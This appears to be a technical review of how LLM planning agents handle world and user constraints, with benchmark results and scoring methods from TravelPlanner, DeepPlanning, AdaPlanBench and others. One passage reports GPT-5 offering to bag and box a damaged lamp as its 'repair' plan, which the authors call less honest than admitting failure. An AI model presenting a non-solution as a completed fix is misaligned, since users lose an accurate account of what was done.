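# How language-model agents can be made to respect world and user constraints when they plan

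## What counts as respecting a constraint?

A large language model produces text by predicting what comes next. A language-model agent lets such a model use tools to pursue a goal that a person has set. It can search a database, run a command, fill a shopping cart or direct a robot. Its plans have to respect limits in the world, such as a sold-out flight or a door that will not open, and limits from the user, such as a budget or a diet without meat. Agents often write plans that ignore these limits, and researchers have proposed many ways to prevent this. Judging those methods requires precise terms for what a plan violated, and much of that vocabulary is older than language models.

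An agent works in a loop in which the model reads the request, writes some reasoning and names an action. The software around it carries out the action and returns the result, an *observation*, which the model reads before choosing again. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) describes ReAct, a common prompting method, as this interleaving of reasoning and action. Sometimes the loop ends in a finished document. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test of travel and shopping agents, allows up to 400 tool calls per task, after which the agent delivers a minute-by-minute itinerary or a filled cart. In other settings the plan never exists as a whole, because each action follows from the last observation. A checker can read a finished itinerary before anyone acts on it, but has much less to check while a plan is still being made.

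One household task can illustrate most of the definitions. It comes from *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a standard test, or benchmark, of household planning by Liu, Qian and colleagues. A user asks an agent to get the wrinkles out of a suit. The house has no iron, and the user dislikes tools that generate high heat. Suppose also that there is a garment steamer in a cupboard and a spray bottle under the sink.

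### States, actions and goals

*Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) traces classical planning to STRIPS, a formalism from the 1970s. STRIPS describes the world at any moment as a *state*, a set of facts that are true, such as "the suit has wrinkles", "the suit is in the wardrobe" and "the steamer is in the cupboard". An *action* has a *precondition*, which must be true before anyone can take the action, and an *effect*, which is what the action changes. A planning problem consists of a set of actions, a starting state and a goal.

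A *plan* is a sequence of actions. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) gives the conditions for a plan to work. Executing actions a₀, a₁, …, aₘ produces states s₀, s₁, …, sₘ₊₁. The precondition of each action aᵢ has to be true in state sᵢ, its effect turns sᵢ into sᵢ₊₁, and the goal has to hold in the last state.

For the suit, one action might be "mist the cloth". Its precondition is a full spray bottle in hand and the suit on a hanger, and its effect is a damp suit. "Smooth it and hang it overnight" requires a damp suit and leaves a dry one with fewer wrinkles. "Press with the iron" requires an iron in hand, which no sequence of actions in this house can achieve. The agent could carry out "steam the suit", since the steamer is there, it has water and the socket works, so the only thing wrong with that plan is that the user does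 not want it.

An agent often gets some sign that its plan has broken a limit set by the environment, such as a failed command or an empty search result. But an action that breaks a limit set by a person may still succeed, and then the agent learns of its mistake only if someone objects.

Classical planning also makes a strong assumption about the environment. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) defines that environment as discrete, deterministic and fully observable, so the planner knows every relevant fact and each action has one known result. Agents seldom work under these conditions. An agent that has not opened a cupboard does not know whether there is an iron in it. It must take some actions only to gather information, and it has to plan from what it believes, even though the plan's success depends on what is true. Sometimes an agent cannot make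 a complete plan in advance. Huang and colleagues used a game in which the player searches a house of unknown layout for a coin, and they had to supply the full map before they could ask for a plan.

Constraints are harder to meet when an agent doesn't already have the relevant information, as early results from *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) show. In this benchmark, agents plan trips of three to seven days using a database of flights, hotels and restaurants. With GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model, 0.6% of plans met every requirement when the agent had to look up the information itself, compared with 4.4% when the researchers fixed the destination cities and supplied the relevant information.

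### Kinds of constraint

Huang and colleagues define a constraint as added information that restricts what a plan may do without otherwise changing the task. In their examples, a red toy block sits on a blue one, and the task is to reverse them. One constraint, "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after", makes the plan longer. Another, "The number of blocks in each stack should not exceed 1 at any time", rules out every plan because the goal is itself a stack of two. An agent can then respect the constraint only by reporting that the task is impossible. Many benchmarks never test for this. Xie and colleagues, for instance, made sure that every request had at least one workable answer.

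A *world constraint* is a limit set by the environment, such as the missing iron. A *user constraint* is a limit set by the person the agent serves, such as the dislike of heat. Most constraints are easy to classify this way, but some are not. Xie and colleagues also score unstated "commonsense" constraints, such as not repeating a restaurant during a trip. The environment allows a repeat visit, so this constraint is a guess about what users want, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people's ideas of common sense differ. Laws and operating procedures are also hard to classify, because they come from outside the user but people can physically break them.

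A *hard constraint* must hold or the plan fails, whereas a *soft preference* only makes a plan better or worse. Satisfying preferences can't make up for violating a hard constraint. Gerevini and Long (2006) formalized this distinction in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, which extended PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems. They give each soft preference a weight, which is the penalty for violating it. In their worked example, three preferences have weights of 10, 5 and 1. One plan violates the first and third and scores 11, while another violates the second and third and scores 6. Both plans are acceptable, but the second is better because its total penalty is lower.

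(The word "hard" needs some care. In *TravelPlanner* it is the name for requirements that the user states, such as a budget or a room type, and the commonsense rules are just as compulsory for a passing plan.)

People rarely say whether a preference is a hard constraint or a soft one. "I dislike tools that generate high heat" could be a veto, perhaps after an accident, or a mild preference that the user would drop if the suit had to be ready in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues treat it as a veto, but acknowledge that real preferences are often softer and vaguer than their format allows. An agent that treats every preference as hard will report that some feasible tasks are impossible, while one that mistakes a hard constraint for a soft one may choose a plan the user cannot accept.

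Constraints also differ in how much of the plan one has to read to check them. A *local constraint* concerns one step, such as whether that step uses a hot tool. A *global constraint* concerns the whole plan. If the user adds that the suit must be ready by eight tomorrow and that the agent may spend at most ten dollars, neither requirement can be checked from a single step. Zhang and colleagues give a shopping case in which choosing the cheapest version of each item doesn't give the lowest total, because a more expensive item makes a coupon apply. An agent can therefore make a sensible choice at each step and still violate a global constraint. In *TravelPlanner*, even with all the information supplied, GPT-4-Turbo met the budget in only 25% to 37% of plans, depending on the difficulty of the request, but it never repeated an attraction.

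The last distinction is between *stated* constraints and *hidden* ones, which the agent has to find. Both limits on the suit could be hidden. If the user says only "get the wrinkles out", the agent may learn that there is no iron by looking for one, and that the user dislikes heat by asking or by proposing the steamer and being told no. Zhang and colleagues deliberately build hidden limits into their tasks, such as a museum that is closed on the planned day or a clothing size that the shopper never mentions and the agent must look up. A hidden constraint can still be a hard one, as the closed museum is.

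### Valid, successful and optimal plans

Kumar and Cohen distinguish three senses in which a plan can be good. A *valid* plan violates no constraint. A *successful* plan is valid and also reaches the goal. An *optimal* plan is successful and uses the fewest steps possible, though other settings might instead minimize cost or the weighted sum of broken preferences.

Older work on planning often calls a plan valid only if it also reaches the goal. The narrower sense, which requires only that a plan obey the constraints, is more useful for studying constraints because it distinguishes obeying them from achieving the goal. If an agent must remove wrinkles from a suit without using an iron or heat, brushing the suit and putting it back in the wardrobe is a valid plan, but it leaves the suit as wrinkled as before. Misting and smoothing the cloth is also valid, and whether it succeeds depends on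 the cloth. Steaming would remove the wrinkles, but it is invalid because it uses heat, so it does not count as a success.

The three measures gave different results in an experiment by Kumar and Cohen. They had DeepSeek V3, a model from late 2024, find paths between two rooms on an 8-by-8 grid, where a valid path never crosses a wall or leaves the grid. With instructions alone, 16% of its plans were valid and none reached the target. With ReAct prompting, 48% were valid, 41% reached the target and 37% were optimal. Most of the ReAct plans that failed were invalid, and the valid ones usually reached the target.

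They also explain why the first violation deserves special attention. If a plan has the agent walk through a wall at step four, the agent's position at step five is undefined, and so is everything else after the invalid action. The same is true of a suit plan that opens with "heat the iron". The argument does not apply to user constraints. If a plan steams the suit when the user has forbidden it, the suit's state is still well defined, and a checker can continue counting violations in the rest of the plan.

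### Scoring constraints and scoring plans

Suppose an agent writes two plans, each subject to five constraints. One plan satisfies all five and the other satisfies four. Nine of the ten constraints hold, so the per-constraint score is 90%. Only one of the two plans satisfies every constraint, so the whole-plan score is 50%.

Xie and colleagues call these the micro and macro pass rates. The micro rate is the share of applicable constraints, pooled across all plans, that are satisfied. The macro rate is the share of plans that satisfy every constraint in a given group. Their *final pass rate* is the strictest measure, the share of plans that satisfy every constraint tested, including both commonsense rules and user requirements. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) uses these measures unchanged. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) apply the micro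 and macro rates to writing tasks, calling them instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy.

The distance between the two kinds of score can be very large. These are the *TravelPlanner* results for GPT-4-Turbo with all the information supplied:

| | Constraints met (micro) | Plans meeting all of them (macro) |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense rules | 80.6% | 15.2% |
| User requirements | 44.3% | 23.1% |
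| Everything together (final pass rate) | – | 4.4% |

Newer models score higher, but there is still a large gap between their partial-credit scores and the share of their plans that are fully correct. In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 85.8 out of 100 on a composite measure of travel planning that gives partial credit. Only 35.0% of its travel plans were correct throughout. The second figure is the relevant one for a traveler, since a single missed connection can spoil an otherwise sound trip. Researchers can still use the per-constraint score to see which rules a method helps with.

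If a plan passes only when it meets every constraint, the share of plans that pass depends on how violations are spread across plans as well as how many there are. Suppose two plans have five constraints each, and two of the ten constraints are violated. The per-constraint score is 80%, but one plan passes if both violations are in the other, and neither passes if each contains one. Xie and colleagues ran a simple program that always took the cheapest option. It met 72.0% of the commonsense constraints, but none of its plans met all of them.

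Part of the gap is plain arithmetic. If an agent violates each of N constraints with probability ε, and the violations are independent, the chance that it keeps them all is

(1 − ε)ᴺ,

a formula that *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives for chains of reasoning steps. An agent that keeps each constraint 95% of the time keeps all ten about 60% of the time, and all twenty about 36%. To get nine plans in ten past twenty constraints, it would have to keep each one about 99.5% of the time.

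Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on short writing tasks with up to twelve simultaneous rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a forbidden letter. Failures on different rules were close to independent, with an average correlation of 0.067. With eight rules, the models kept each one about 41% of the time and all eight only 5.7% of the time. If every model kept each rule 41% of the time independently, all eight would be kept less than 0.1% of the time. The observed figure is higher, probably because it pools strong and weak models, and a few strong ones account for most of the successes. The rate for each rule also fell as rules were added, to about 92% of its previous value with each addition. A calculation that holds the rate at 95% as rules are added is therefore optimistic.

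Results from writing tasks may not carry over to planning, and constraints do not always fail independently. When Vasileva had models pick out objects in images under several conditions, the failures had a correlation of 0.89, because a model that misread the scene got everything wrong at once. Planning probably falls somewhere between the two tasks. One wrong date can ruin the flight, the hotel and the museum visit together, and such shared causes make the whole-plan score better than the formula predicts. Constraints can also conflict, as when the missing iron pushes the agent towards the steamer that the user does not want. The *TravelPlanner* figures come close to the simple formula. With eight commonsense rules kept 80.6% of the time, the formula predicts that all eight will hold in about 18% of plans, and the observed figure was 15.2%. Some of that agreement is luck, because the eight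 rules varied widely in difficulty.

Scores also depend on the checker. Harada and colleagues compared a rule-based program with GPT-4o acting as judge. In one setting, 21.3% of responses followed every instruction according to the program, compared with 65.7% according to GPT-4o.

### Where a method can intervene

A method could intervene at five points to keep the agent from using the steamer. Before planning, the agent can ask the user about heat and look through the cupboards, or someone can write the available actions down formally so that a search program does the planning. While the model writes the plan, a running record of what is currently true can keep it from relying on an iron it has already failed to find. Once the plan is complete, a *verifier*, a program or model that checks plans against constraints, can report that step three uses a hot tool, and the model can change that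 step. During execution, software can intercept the command that switches the steamer on. Training can also alter the model so that it proposes the steamer less often.

An agent that checks constraints later knows more about the true state of the world but can undo fewer of its steps. The timing of the check also affects what the agent needs when it works for a real user. Kumar and Cohen tested a form of ReAct that consults a verifier about every proposed action during the task. Their own method uses the verifier only beforehand, on practice problems, and puts the corrected steps into the prompt. The agent then plans without the verifier.

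## Why is it not enough to state the constraints in the prompt?

The simplest way to make an agent respect a constraint is to write it into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it plans. Most planning benchmarks test how well this works. The agent receives a request that states its requirements, makes a plan, and loses marks for each requirement the plan breaks. Scores have risen a lot since 2024, but in the best DeepPlanning results from March 2026, about four in ten plans still had at least one error.

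### Trips and shopping carts

Xie and colleagues built TravelPlanner in early 2024 from 1,225 trip requests. An agent has six tools for searching nearly four million records on cities, flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and places to stay. It also has a notebook for saving what it finds, and must deliver a plan within 30 steps. Twenty graduate students wrote workable plans for the requests, taking about 12 minutes on each. The researchers then reset each budget based on the cost of the student's plan, so the budgets leave little slack.

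The benchmark includes commonsense rules, user requirements and environment constraints. The user requirements cover the budget and, in harder requests, rooms, food or transport. The environment constraints are gaps in the data, such as the lack of a flight between two cities on a given day. Xie and colleagues do not score these gaps separately, because an agent that cannot find a flight usually invents one or leaves the plan incomplete, and the commonsense rules forbid both.

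GPT-4-Turbo got 0.6% of plans right, and the other four models that had to do their own research produced no correct plans. Better prompting did not help. With all the information supplied, GPT-3.5-Turbo got between 0.4% and 0.7% of plans right under four prompting methods, including ReAct and Reflexion, which has the agent critique a failed attempt before trying again. The simple program that always picks the cheapest option met all of the user's requirements in 31.8% of its plans, compared with 23.1% for GPT-4-Turbo, though it failed on the commonsense rules.

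Some failures began while the agents were gathering information. GPT-4-Turbo saved the results of about one flight search per trip, while the students' plans needed two to four. The database covers 2022, but some agents searched for dates in the wrong year, got no results, and repeated the search until they ran out of attempts. Many errors remained even when the agents were given all the information they needed. More than a fifth of GPT-4-Turbo's plans still contained details that were not in the data, and in one case the agent gave the same flight number for the outward and return journeys. Only 29% to 37% of plans respected the host's minimum stay.

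These figures describe models from 2022 and 2023, and systems that combine a language model with other software have since scored far higher on the same test. DeepPlanning, which Zhang and colleagues released in January 2026, is a better guide to recent models. It has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. The designers started each task with a skeleton, such as two cities and a date, added the user's requirements and then the hidden limits, and adjusted the database until exactly one best answer remained. This lets a program check the answers. For travel tasks, a language model first converts the written itinerary into a fixed format, and the program then runs 21 commonsense checks and a test for each requirement.

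In January the leading model was GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, with 44.6% of tasks fully correct on average across the two domains. On 3 March 2026 Zhang and colleagues revised some shopping tasks, corrected wrong entries in the answer key and added newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 then led with 58.9%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 48.2%. These are some of the March scores:

| | Travel, partial credit (out of 100) | Travel, fully correct | Shopping, fully correct |
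|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.2 | 61.5% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 85.8 | 35.0% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 75.1 | 22.7% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4 | 5.9% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 42.1 | 0.4% | 13.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 earned slightly less partial credit than GPT-5.2 but produced far more correct trips, because its mistakes were concentrated in fewer trips. Skill in one domain is also a poor predictor of skill in the other. Gemini 3 Flash did best at shopping of the models listed but got only about one trip in seventeen right. Models released since March will probably do better than any of these.

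Zhang and colleagues also read 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 and counted the faults; a single run could contain several. In 80 failed travel runs, they found 101 failures to fit the whole plan together, such as overlapping appointments or a string of similar restaurants. They found another 86 violations of limits that the request did not mention, such as booking four people on a flight with two seats left. In the 60 failed shopping runs, they found 52 faults of the first kind and 21 of the second. The agents also violated explicit requirements, but they found it harder to detect unstated limits in the environment.

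### Constraints that surface one at a time

A user rarely lists every constraint at the start. AdaPlanBench (Liu et al., June 2026) tests agents on constraints that they learn about only after breaking them. Its 307 household tasks come from MacGyver, an older collection of problems that require improvised use of objects. AdaPlanBench removes the original lists of permitted tools and keeps the tasks that need several steps.

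They then built the constraints by blocking the obvious answers. Three language models proposed plans for a task, and another model listed the tools in those plans. Each tool could be ruled out by a world constraint ("there is no iron at home") or suggest a user constraint about one of its attributes, such as high heat. The three models then planned again under these constraints, and their new plans supplied more. By the end of three rounds, a checker, GPT-5.4, had removed constraints that were vague, contradictory or incompatible with a known solution, so every task should still have an answer.

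In one task, the agent has to open a tight jar of pickles. At the middle level of difficulty, the house lacks six objects, including a butter knife and a rubber mallet, and the user has fourteen dislikes, which rule out methods such as prying under the lid, running water over it and striking the jar. The average task at this level has about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints.

The agent sees only the task at first. It proposes a full plan, and GPT-5.4, now acting as judge, compares the plan with the hidden list. A simulated user, played by another model, then tells the agent which constraints it has broken, and the agent writes a new plan. If a plan breaks both world and user constraints, the simulated user mentions only the world constraints and leaves the user constraints for a later turn. A run ends as soon as a plan breaks no constraints. It also ends, as a failure, after 20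 turns or when the agent spends two turns in a row breaking only constraints it has already been told about. Almost no runs reached 20 turns, and the average length was between four and seven.

The valid-plan rate is the share of runs that end with a plan that breaks no constraint. To count towards accuracy, a plan must also average at least 4 on each of eight qualities, including physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety, which three more language models rate from 1 to 5. In the terms used for other benchmarks, the valid-plan rate counts valid plans and accuracy roughly counts successful ones.

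| | Valid-plan rate | Accuracy | Repeated violations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 85.3% | 61.9% | 0.64 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 90.2% | 43.3% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 77.0% | 35.5% | 1.36 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.7% | 29.3% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.1% | 17.9% | 0.80 |

The last column counts only violations of constraints that the simulated user had already mentioned, so it is AdaPlanBench's closest measure of how often agents break constraints they have been given. Across all ten models that Liu and colleagues tested, about 18% of runs ended early because the agent kept repeating known violations. Such repetition was rare for the best models. By the end of a typical task, GPT-5 had been given more than twenty constraints, and it repeated a known violation about four times per ten tasks.

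Gemini-3.1-Pro repeated itself just as rarely and found a valid plan more often than any other model, yet its accuracy was half that of GPT-5. Many of its plans obeyed the user but did not work. Asked to smooth a wrinkled shirt without the usual tools, it proposed laying the shirt on the floor and putting a mattress on it for an hour. Asked to clear a blocked toilet, it proposed filling the bowl with ice cubes and flushing, expecting the ice to ram the blockage loose, but ice floats. GPT-5 made similar mistakes less often. Asked to repair a lamp with a damaged cord, it proposed covering the plug with a bag, writing a warning on the bag and storing the lamp in a box. This was safe and broke no constraint, but it did not repair the lamp. It would have been more honest to tell the owner that it had found no acceptable repair.

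Across the ten models, the more accurate ones tended to trigger more new user constraints per turn (correlation 0.92). Liu and colleagues suggest that strong models try more varied plans after a rejection and so discover more of the hidden constraints. But ten models is a small sample, and a detailed plan that names many objects will also trigger more constraints than a vague one.

The researchers also ran the tasks with only one kind of constraint present. Every model they tested did worse with user constraints alone than with world constraints alone, and worst with both. The likely reason is that a world constraint such as a missing butter knife rules out one object, while a user constraint such as a dislike of prying rules out every tool that could be used to pry. The result may therefore depend more on how much each constraint forbids than on whether it comes from the user or the world.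 In DeepPlanning, agents had more trouble with the limits of the environment, which were hidden, than with the user's requirements, which were stated in the request.

### Repeating the constraints, and criticizing the plan

Liu and colleagues tested whether reminders would keep four models from breaking constraints they had already been given. At every turn, the prompt included a complete list of the constraints disclosed so far. The valid-plan rate typically rose by 5 to 15 points, but accuracy rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models.

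Between 9% and 32% of runs had ended without a valid plan, depending on the model, so a reminder that recovers 5 to 15 points removes a sizeable part of the problem, and it takes almost no effort to add. But most of the recovered plans were not good enough to count as successes. The reminder listed what to avoid but didn't help the agent find a plan that would work.

In the other experiment, the agent received feedback on the plan itself. When a plan broke no constraint but fell short on quality, the agent learned which qualities had scored badly and why, and had up to six more turns to improve it. Accuracy rose by around 10 points, but the valid-plan rate fell by about 20 points for the two proprietary models and about 40 for the two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. While revising their plans, the agents broke constraints that the earlier versions had satisfied.

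Liu and colleagues propose that this is a *recency bias*, in which the model fixes the problem raised in the latest message and drops older requirements. The experiment can't show whether they are right, because many constraints in AdaPlanBench are still hidden when the first valid plan appears. Suppose an agent has avoided every rubber tool by chance. If the critic then says that the jar needs a better grip, the agent may switch to a rubber mat and only afterwards be told that the user dislikes rubber tools. The new plan breaks a constraint that the old plan satisfied, even though the agent has forgotten nothing. A fairer test would count only violations of constraints already revealed to the agent.

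### How far to trust the judges

Language models make most of the measurements in AdaPlanBench, and Liu and colleagues checked those measurements against human judgments. In 30 runs, the model judge's list of broken constraints matched the human majority exactly on 90% of turns and was off by at most one constraint on 161 of 166. That is good agreement for a single turn, but if errors are independent, the judge has only a little over a 50% chance of getting every turn exactly right in a run of five or six. A false alarm can make the agent abandon a good plan, and a missed violation can end the run with a plan that the user would reject.

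The quality ratings are less certain. Eight annotators with doctoral-level training reviewed 240 runs, one annotator per run. On six of the eight qualities, the human score equaled the average of the three model judges in at least 60% of cases. The exceptions were physical plausibility and effectiveness, the qualities on which the tested models failed most often. Much of the gap between valid plans and accurate ones therefore depends on the ratings that the annotators agreed with least.

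The gap also depends on the score a plan needs to pass, although the mattress and ice-cube examples would fail by any standard. If a plan needs an average of only 3 on each quality, Gemini-3.1-Pro's accuracy doubles to 68.7% and GPT-5's rises to 84.7%. If it needs a perfect 5, GPT-5 falls to 14.7% and GPT-5-Mini overtakes it. The order of the models stays roughly the same at most thresholds, so the ranking is more reliable than any one percentage.

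The simulated user is another simplification. Its messages clearly describe every violation the judge reports and include a reminder if the constraint has come up before. Annotators rated the messages 4.45 out of 5 for reasonableness, but real people overlook things, change their minds and give up a preference when they see its consequences. Few would have fourteen separate preferences about how to open a jar. AdaPlanBench is a good test of whether an agent can persist as new constraints keep arriving, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often an agent would fail in an ordinary kitchen.

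DeepPlanning does not use model judges for scoring, which makes its results easier to reproduce, but its answer key contained errors. After corrections and revisions in March 2026, GPT-5.2's shopping score rose from 54.2% to 61.4% with no change to the model.

### Constraints that arrive in mid-conversation

Users also add requirements after they have seen a plan. Oh, Kim and Oh (2025), in *Flex-TravelPlanner*, took 120 requests from TravelPlanner, supplied all the necessary travel information, and varied when each constraint arrived. Sometimes the model received everything at once. In other conversations it made a plan first and then had to revise it for a further constraint. The set of constraints was the same each time. The table gives the share that the final plans satisfied, for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both models from 2024:

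| | GPT-4o: budget | GPT-4o: room and food rules | Llama: budget | Llama: room and food rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 52% | 66% | 44% | 57% |
| Budget arrives last | 63% | 62% | 67% | 62% |
| A room or food rule arrives last | 47% | 62% | 45% | 63% |

The order in which the constraints were given strongly affected whether the models met the budget. When a request such as a non-smoking room came after the budget, the models often changed the hotel and exceeded the budget. Plans went from within budget to over budget more often than the reverse. When the budget came last, both models met it more often than when all the constraints were in one message.

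A simpler explanation for the budget column than recency bias is that the budget is a global constraint, while the room and food rules are local. Any change to a room or restaurant alters the total, so a model that revises one item has to add everything up again. Adjusting a plan to fit the budget is easier, since a model can often cut costs on one item without changing the rest. Recency bias would also explain the budget column, but it should make models break the room and food rules more often when the budget comes after them, and those results barely changed.

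Oh and colleagues also wrote 134 conversations in which a late request conflicted with the budget. For instance, the user would ask to eat at a certain kind of restaurant at least twice "if possible", but the researchers had set the budget too low for that. The models should have given up the preference, but GPT-4o broke the budget to satisfy it in 59% of cases and Llama did so in 62%. Recency is a more natural explanation here, because the wording marked the newer request as optional. The models might also have failed to work out that the two requests conflicted.

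The study covers only constraints that users add. Its framework allows for constraints that change, such as a budget that drops from $1,700 to $1,500, but the experiments exclude them to keep every request solvable. A changed constraint may be harder to follow, because the old figure remains in the conversation and the model has to use the new one instead.

### Why models break constraints they have read

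The model may neglect the text of the constraint, particularly when it sits among thousands of words of search results, but this can't be the main reason that plans fail to work. Xie and colleagues suspected similar neglect when GPT-4-Turbo confused flight numbers it had been given. In AdaPlanBench's reminder experiment, repeating the constraints produced more valid plans, which supports neglect as a partial cause, but it did little for accuracy. A constraint can also do damage without being buried in other text. Huang, Mohan and colleagues found that a single added sentence could halve performance.

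A more likely explanation is that language models are weak at searching over whole plans. A model writes a plan from beginning to end, which Xie and colleagues argue makes it hard to compare where different choices would lead. To meet a tight budget, an agent may have to go back and replace the hotel it chose for the first day, and give up other choices that depended on it. The most common failures in DeepPlanning and the trouble with budgets in Flex-TravelPlanner are of this kind.

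With the same constraints in the prompt, GPT-5.2 got 0.4% of DeepPlanning's trips right without prior reasoning and 35.0% at its highest reasoning setting. It evidently understood the constraints well enough to follow them more often when it could reason first. Some of the improvement may have come from research instead, since GPT-5.2 made about 224 tool calls per trip at the highest setting. Reasoning also doesn't always help, as Qwen 3.5 Plus did slightly better without it on the March leaderboard.

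In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) claimed that planning in language models depends on two separate abilities. They used ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about formal planning problems. Some questions ask which actions are possible now, or what state an action would produce. Others ask whether a fact can ever become true, or which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan.

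Their analysis borrows from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is σ(θ − b), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. With two abilities the formula becomes

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Huang and colleagues divide the task into two abilities. Operational reasoning covers single actions and their immediate results, and structural enumeration covers what is reachable over many steps. A model's chances of success on the two are multiplied, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on the first and a 10% chance on the second answers correctly 9% of the time. This two-ability account fitted the answers of eleven open-weight models better than an account with a single ability. Operational reasoning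 improved with larger models and longer reasoning, but structural enumeration hardly improved.

If this is right, it would explain why agents handle local constraints better than global ones. An agent can check that a hotel allows pets by looking at one step, but to know whether the budget can still work after booking that hotel, it needs some grasp of all the plans that are still possible. Asking a model to think harder would then help mostly with local constraints.

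The evidence for two separate abilities is limited. The model with two abilities predicted unseen answers correctly only slightly more often than the model with one, 86.1% of the time against 84.7%. Interventions also did not separate the abilities cleanly. A memory of past mistakes, which should have helped mainly with single actions, raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on finding necessary facts from 53.8% to 65.4%. The study included no proprietary models and none larger than 27 billion parameters. On DeepPlanning, GPT-5.2 planned 35.0% of trips correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 planned 61.5%, so better models do seem to satisfy whole-plan constraints more often, although planning a trip is a different task from solving a formal puzzle.

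The remaining explanation is that the agent loses track of the state of the world. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes looked up a price of 100 yuan correctly but wrote 150 in the itinerary, which made any later budget calculation wrong even if the model had read the limit carefully. Huang and colleagues tested how much correct information about states helps. They gave two models a complete, verified list of what was reachable for questions about whether certain facts could become true, and accuracy rose by 13 to 15 points. The models did worse with a partial list than with no list, and a false list cut Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by about 23 points. When that model had to write a program to produce the list itself, it often described the problem incorrectly and scored 35.4%, compared with 56.9% when it reasoned through the question without a program.

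## Does it help to make the agent track the state of the world?

*State grounding* means tying each decision to an explicit account of what is currently true in the environment. In the experiments on formal planning questions, models were more accurate when given a correct list of facts and less accurate when given a false one. Getting a correct account is difficult. Researchers have taken it from a robot's camera, the model's own written notes, or a separate program that keeps the record.

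### Two early forms

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built a system called SayCan for a kitchen robot. Asked to help with a spill, a language model on its own might offer to vacuum it up, even if the robot has no vacuum cleaner. SayCan restricts the model to a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge", and scores each skill in two ways. The language model estimates p(ℓ | i), the probability that the skill described by ℓ is a sensible next step for instruction i. Another network looks through the robot's camera and estimates the skill's *affordance*, p(c | s, ℓ), which is the probability that the robot would complete the skill from its current state s. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product,

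p(c | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i),

and then scores all the skills again, until the best next step is "done".

Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.5 and "find a sponge" a score of 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the affordances might be 0.05 and 0.9. The products are then 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge.

SayCan, using the 2022 model PaLM, chose a correct plan for 84% of 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, compared with 67% when it ignored affordances. Eleven of the instructions tested whether the robot accounted for its current state. SayCan planned seven of these correctly with affordances and two without them.

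But affordances cover only what the robot can do, so an apple on the counter has a high affordance whether or not the user wants it. A user constraint can affect the choice only through the language model's score, and Ahn and colleagues found that SayCan struggled with requests such as "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". SayCan could handle some of these requests when the language model wrote a short explanation of the request before scoring the skills.

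Unlike SayCan, which needs an affordance estimate for every skill, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) needs only a prompt. It has the model write thoughts between its actions. A thought changes nothing in the environment, but it becomes part of the text the model reads before its next action.

One of the ReAct tests used ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house. The agent types commands such as "open cabinet 2" to complete tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the garbage can. It sees what a cabinet contains only after going there and opening it, and if it tries an action whose precondition isn't met, the game returns a message that nothing happens. With PaLM, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of 134 games, while the best prompt without thoughts solved 45%. Agents prompted without thoughts often lost track of the state of the house.

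Yao and colleagues also tried restricting the thoughts to the state of the environment and what remained to be done. The best prompt of this kind solved only 53% of the games, fewer than with free-form thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) found that ReAct's success came from the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the test tasks, not from mixing thoughts with actions. The same objection could apply to later comparisons of prompting methods in ALFWorld, because each method usually comes with its own worked examples.

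### How a thought steers the next action

Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, measured how much a thought changes what the agent does next. Before each action, the model assigns a probability p(a) to every possible action a. The entropy of these probabilities,

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

is zero when the model is certain of one action, and rises as the probability spreads over more of them. Across the 134 ALFWorld tasks, Llama-3.1-8B had an average entropy of 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with ReAct's thoughts. If the logarithms are natural, this is like going from a choice among 3.4 equally likely actions to a choice among 1.3.

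Low entropy means that the model gives one action most of the probability, but that action may be wrong. In one test, the agent had to heat an apple and had just opened the microwave. With no thought inserted, the model gave "heat" the highest probability but left some for other actions. Kim and colleagues then tried inserting different thoughts. A relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable actions, while false or conflicting thoughts shifted it towards unsuitable ones, even though the full history was still in the prompt. The model relied much more on the thought than on the history.

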